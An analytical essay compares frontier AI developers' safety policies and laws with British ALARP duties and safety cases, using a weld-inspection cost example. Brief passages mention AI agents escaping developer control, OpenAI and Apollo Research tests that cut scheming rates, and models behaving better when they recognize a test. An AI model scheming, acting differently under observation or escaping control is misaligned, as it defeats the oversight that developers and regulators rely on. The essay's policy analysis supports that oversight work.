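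Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". If it couldn't meet that standard, it would have to pause. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Time magazine reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular risk reports.

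The first of those conditions could prevent a delay when one is most needed. If several developers are roughly level, none has to consider itself the leader, so none has to stop, however dangerous the next model looks. Under the old policy, each would have had to judge only its own model. Anthropic replies that stopping alone would achieve little if others carried on, which repeats the argument from careless rivals.

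State law did not obviously prevent Anthropic from changing its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, and the policy remained voluntary. Even a developer that weakens its legally required framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The other two companies also make allowances for rivals with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and its use of them may depend on whether other developers adopt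 similar ones.

These clauses make some sense for misuse. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of people who want help with a weapon, and a rival offers an equally capable model whose filters stop 50%. Attackers will go to the rival, so OpenAI's stricter filters prevent much less harm than they would if the rival's model didn't exist. Both cost-benefit analysis and gross disproportion would then require less of OpenAI, because Δ*p* has fallen. But the least careful developer would then set the standard for everyone.

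The argument doesn't work for a model that escapes its developer's control. A rival's poor test environment doesn't make OpenAI's agents less likely to break into another company. If the rival's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and OpenAI lets its own risk rise from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 1.1% to 2%. A policy could reasonably relax filters in response to a rival, but it should not weaken containment.

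The EU code contains a narrower clause of this kind. A developer doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if anyone can already download a more capable model. This is sensible because a thief would gain little.

| Law or policy | Operative words | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Risks "determined to be acceptable" | A limit, set by the developer |
| California's SB 53 | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish | Disclosure, and keeping one's own promises |
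| New York's RAISE Act, original | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Reasonableness |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended | As in California | Disclosure, and keeping one's own promises |
| US testing framework | "Voluntary framework" | Disclosure to the government, with no published standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Sufficiently minimize" | A limit without a number |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Manageable levels" | A limit without a number |
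| Anthropic, before February 2026 | "Below acceptable levels" | A limit, with a duty to pause |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Delay if ahead and the risk is significant | A limit that depends on competitors |

None of these contains a gross disproportion test.

### Whether frontier AI has good practice

British companies settle most safety questions by following relevant good practice, so the ALARP duty would be much harder to apply to an industry that had none. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) conclude in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. A car maker can work from ISO 26262, an international standard that defines levels of safety integrity, while each AI developer writes its own levels.

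The companies share many methods, as METR's comparison of their policies and the Frontier Model Forum's reports show. These methods don't yet amount to a standard, because nobody has shown how well most of them control the risk. New York's legislature cites the creation and publication of safety frameworks as the industry's "best practice", but writing a document doesn't protect anyone by itself.

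Security is the exception, because AI developers can borrow from ordinary computer security. An appendix to the EU code tells developers to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, and set up alerts for when anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. A developer may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, just as a British employer may depart from an Approved Code of Practice. At a minimum, the defenses must withstand outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. A foreign intelligence agency could spend far more, so a developer that expects an attack from one needs stronger defenses.

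Standards for testing are also emerging. The European Commission's code calls for independent evaluators with access to model versions that have few or no safeguards, and treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

There are few measures to standardize against AI systems that deceive or escape their developers. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, who used a training method to cut the rate of scheming in tests from more than 10% to less than 1%. But the tests were designed to provoke scheming, so neither figure shows how often it happens in ordinary use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. An inspector could ask other developers to try the method but couldn't accept it as enough.

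The EU code is therefore ahead of the industry in some respects. CSET says the code's minimum standard goes "far beyond current industry practices". In a sample framework for developers, METR (2025) interprets the code as requiring companies to "meet and exceed" best practice. A regulator could use the EU code as a British inspector uses an Approved Code of Practice, but only where the EU code is as specific as its security appendix.

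The ALARP duty would still have meaning despite the gaps, since ONR already applies it to new technology that existing practice doesn't fully cover. However, each AI developer would have to argue from first principles about measures that an oil company could decide on by consulting a manual, and the regulator would need enough experts to check the argument.

### Bringing in ALARP and safety cases

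Most proposals for AI safety cases focus on a model's release. The developer would argue, for example, that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, or that monitoring would catch an attempt. Feakins and colleagues think this focus misses much of what makes a safety case useful. They argue that an airliner is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in test flights.

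They would have a developer start before training and continue until it retires the model. It would have to:

1. Identify the events that could cause harm, and record them in a log that assigns someone to deal with each one.
2. Remove the source of the danger if possible.
3. Otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe, through choices in training as well as safeguards at release.
4. Document the risk that remains, and name the person who accepts it.
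5. Connect each claim to its evidence, so that an outsider can find the gaps.

ALARP comes in at the fourth step. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite and no developer could justify a release. They suggest ALARP eases the problem, because the person responsible may accept a risk when reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate.

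If a developer treats extinction as an infinite loss, any measure that reduces its risk is justified at any price, as with Weitzman's dismal theorem. The ALARP test (as low as reasonably practicable) helps only if the developer puts a finite value on extinction or judges proportion without multiplying probability by loss.

Their example of weapons knowledge shows how easily a developer could skip the hardest part, which is justifying the dangerous data it leaves in. The training data contain information about chemical and biological weapons. Because the data are too large to clean completely, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds a second kind of training to catch what the first misses. An ALARP inspector would object that the developer might still be able to remove the worst of the data. It would have to do so unless it could show that the cost to itself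 was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss objections to safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. British engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to confirm what it has already decided. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is built from evidence gathered throughout development. That would help less when a developer is trying to meet a launch date than when it wants to find out whether its system is safe.

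An earlier proposal would have someone write a "risk case" against the system for a regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reject this, noting that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and decided against them. The idea may deserve another look for frontier AI, because so few people outside a company know enough to challenge its safety case, and an opponent with access to the model could find what the developer left out.

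### An example with numbers

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), by Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, shows what a calculation looks like when engineers can measure the risk. Several of them work at HSE. Their model looks for defects in X-rays of welds, which a human inspector would otherwise check for £350 per image. They assume that the inspector is always right, which makes the comparison as hard as possible for the model.

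In tests on 246 images, the model classified two of 64 cracked welds as sound. Under the study's assumptions, a failed weld costs about £97,500 on average, and missing a crack costs half as much. One compromise is for the inspector to check only the welds that the model reports as having a serious defect. If every defect is a crack, this costs less overall than inspecting every weld, provided that more than 87.2% of the welds are sound.

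Despite the title, the method is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Di Francesco and colleagues choose the option with the lowest expected cost, and their definition of ALARP uses the word "disproportionate" without "grossly". With a disproportion factor of ten on the cost of missed cracks, the company could stop inspecting everything only if at least about 98.6% of the welds were sound. A factory with 95% sound welds could use the compromise under their method but would have to keep the inspector under gross disproportion.

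A frontier developer could make this kind of calculation for a model that reads X-rays or processes insurance claims, where it can count the model's mistakes and compare them with a person's. It couldn't do the same for the chance that the model helps someone make a weapon, because it has no set of 246 known attackers to test the model on.

### Who would write the standard

The EU code defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models as the best way to assess and mitigate risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also refer to the industry's consensus. The independent experts who led the EU code's drafting expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, so a few competitors could keep the standard low by not adopting expensive measures.

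Suppose a safeguard would cost each of five developers $100 million and prevent $300 million of harm to other people. If none of them adopts it, it isn't accepted practice, and each saves $100 million. They wouldn't need to conspire, since each can see that if it adopted the safeguard first, it would be expected to keep it.

A developer with spare chips could also push for a standard that is too high for others. It could urge regulators to require every developer to monitor as heavily as OpenAI does, knowing that a smaller rival would have to turn away customers to comply.

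British law avoids the first problem because the duty can require more than good practice. In the example, each developer would have to adopt the safeguard whether or not its rivals had, since the cost is only a third of the benefit. American negligence law works the same way, as the tugboat case showed. The EU code also offers some protection, because it often requires the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice.

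But a regulator must be able to recognize a better safeguard that no company uses. HSE has decades of accident reports to work from. An AI regulator would depend much more on the developers for evidence, unless it could test their models and safeguards itself. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code asked for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit and a review of the code about every two years. At the pace of releases in 2026, a developer could replace its leading model several times between reviews.
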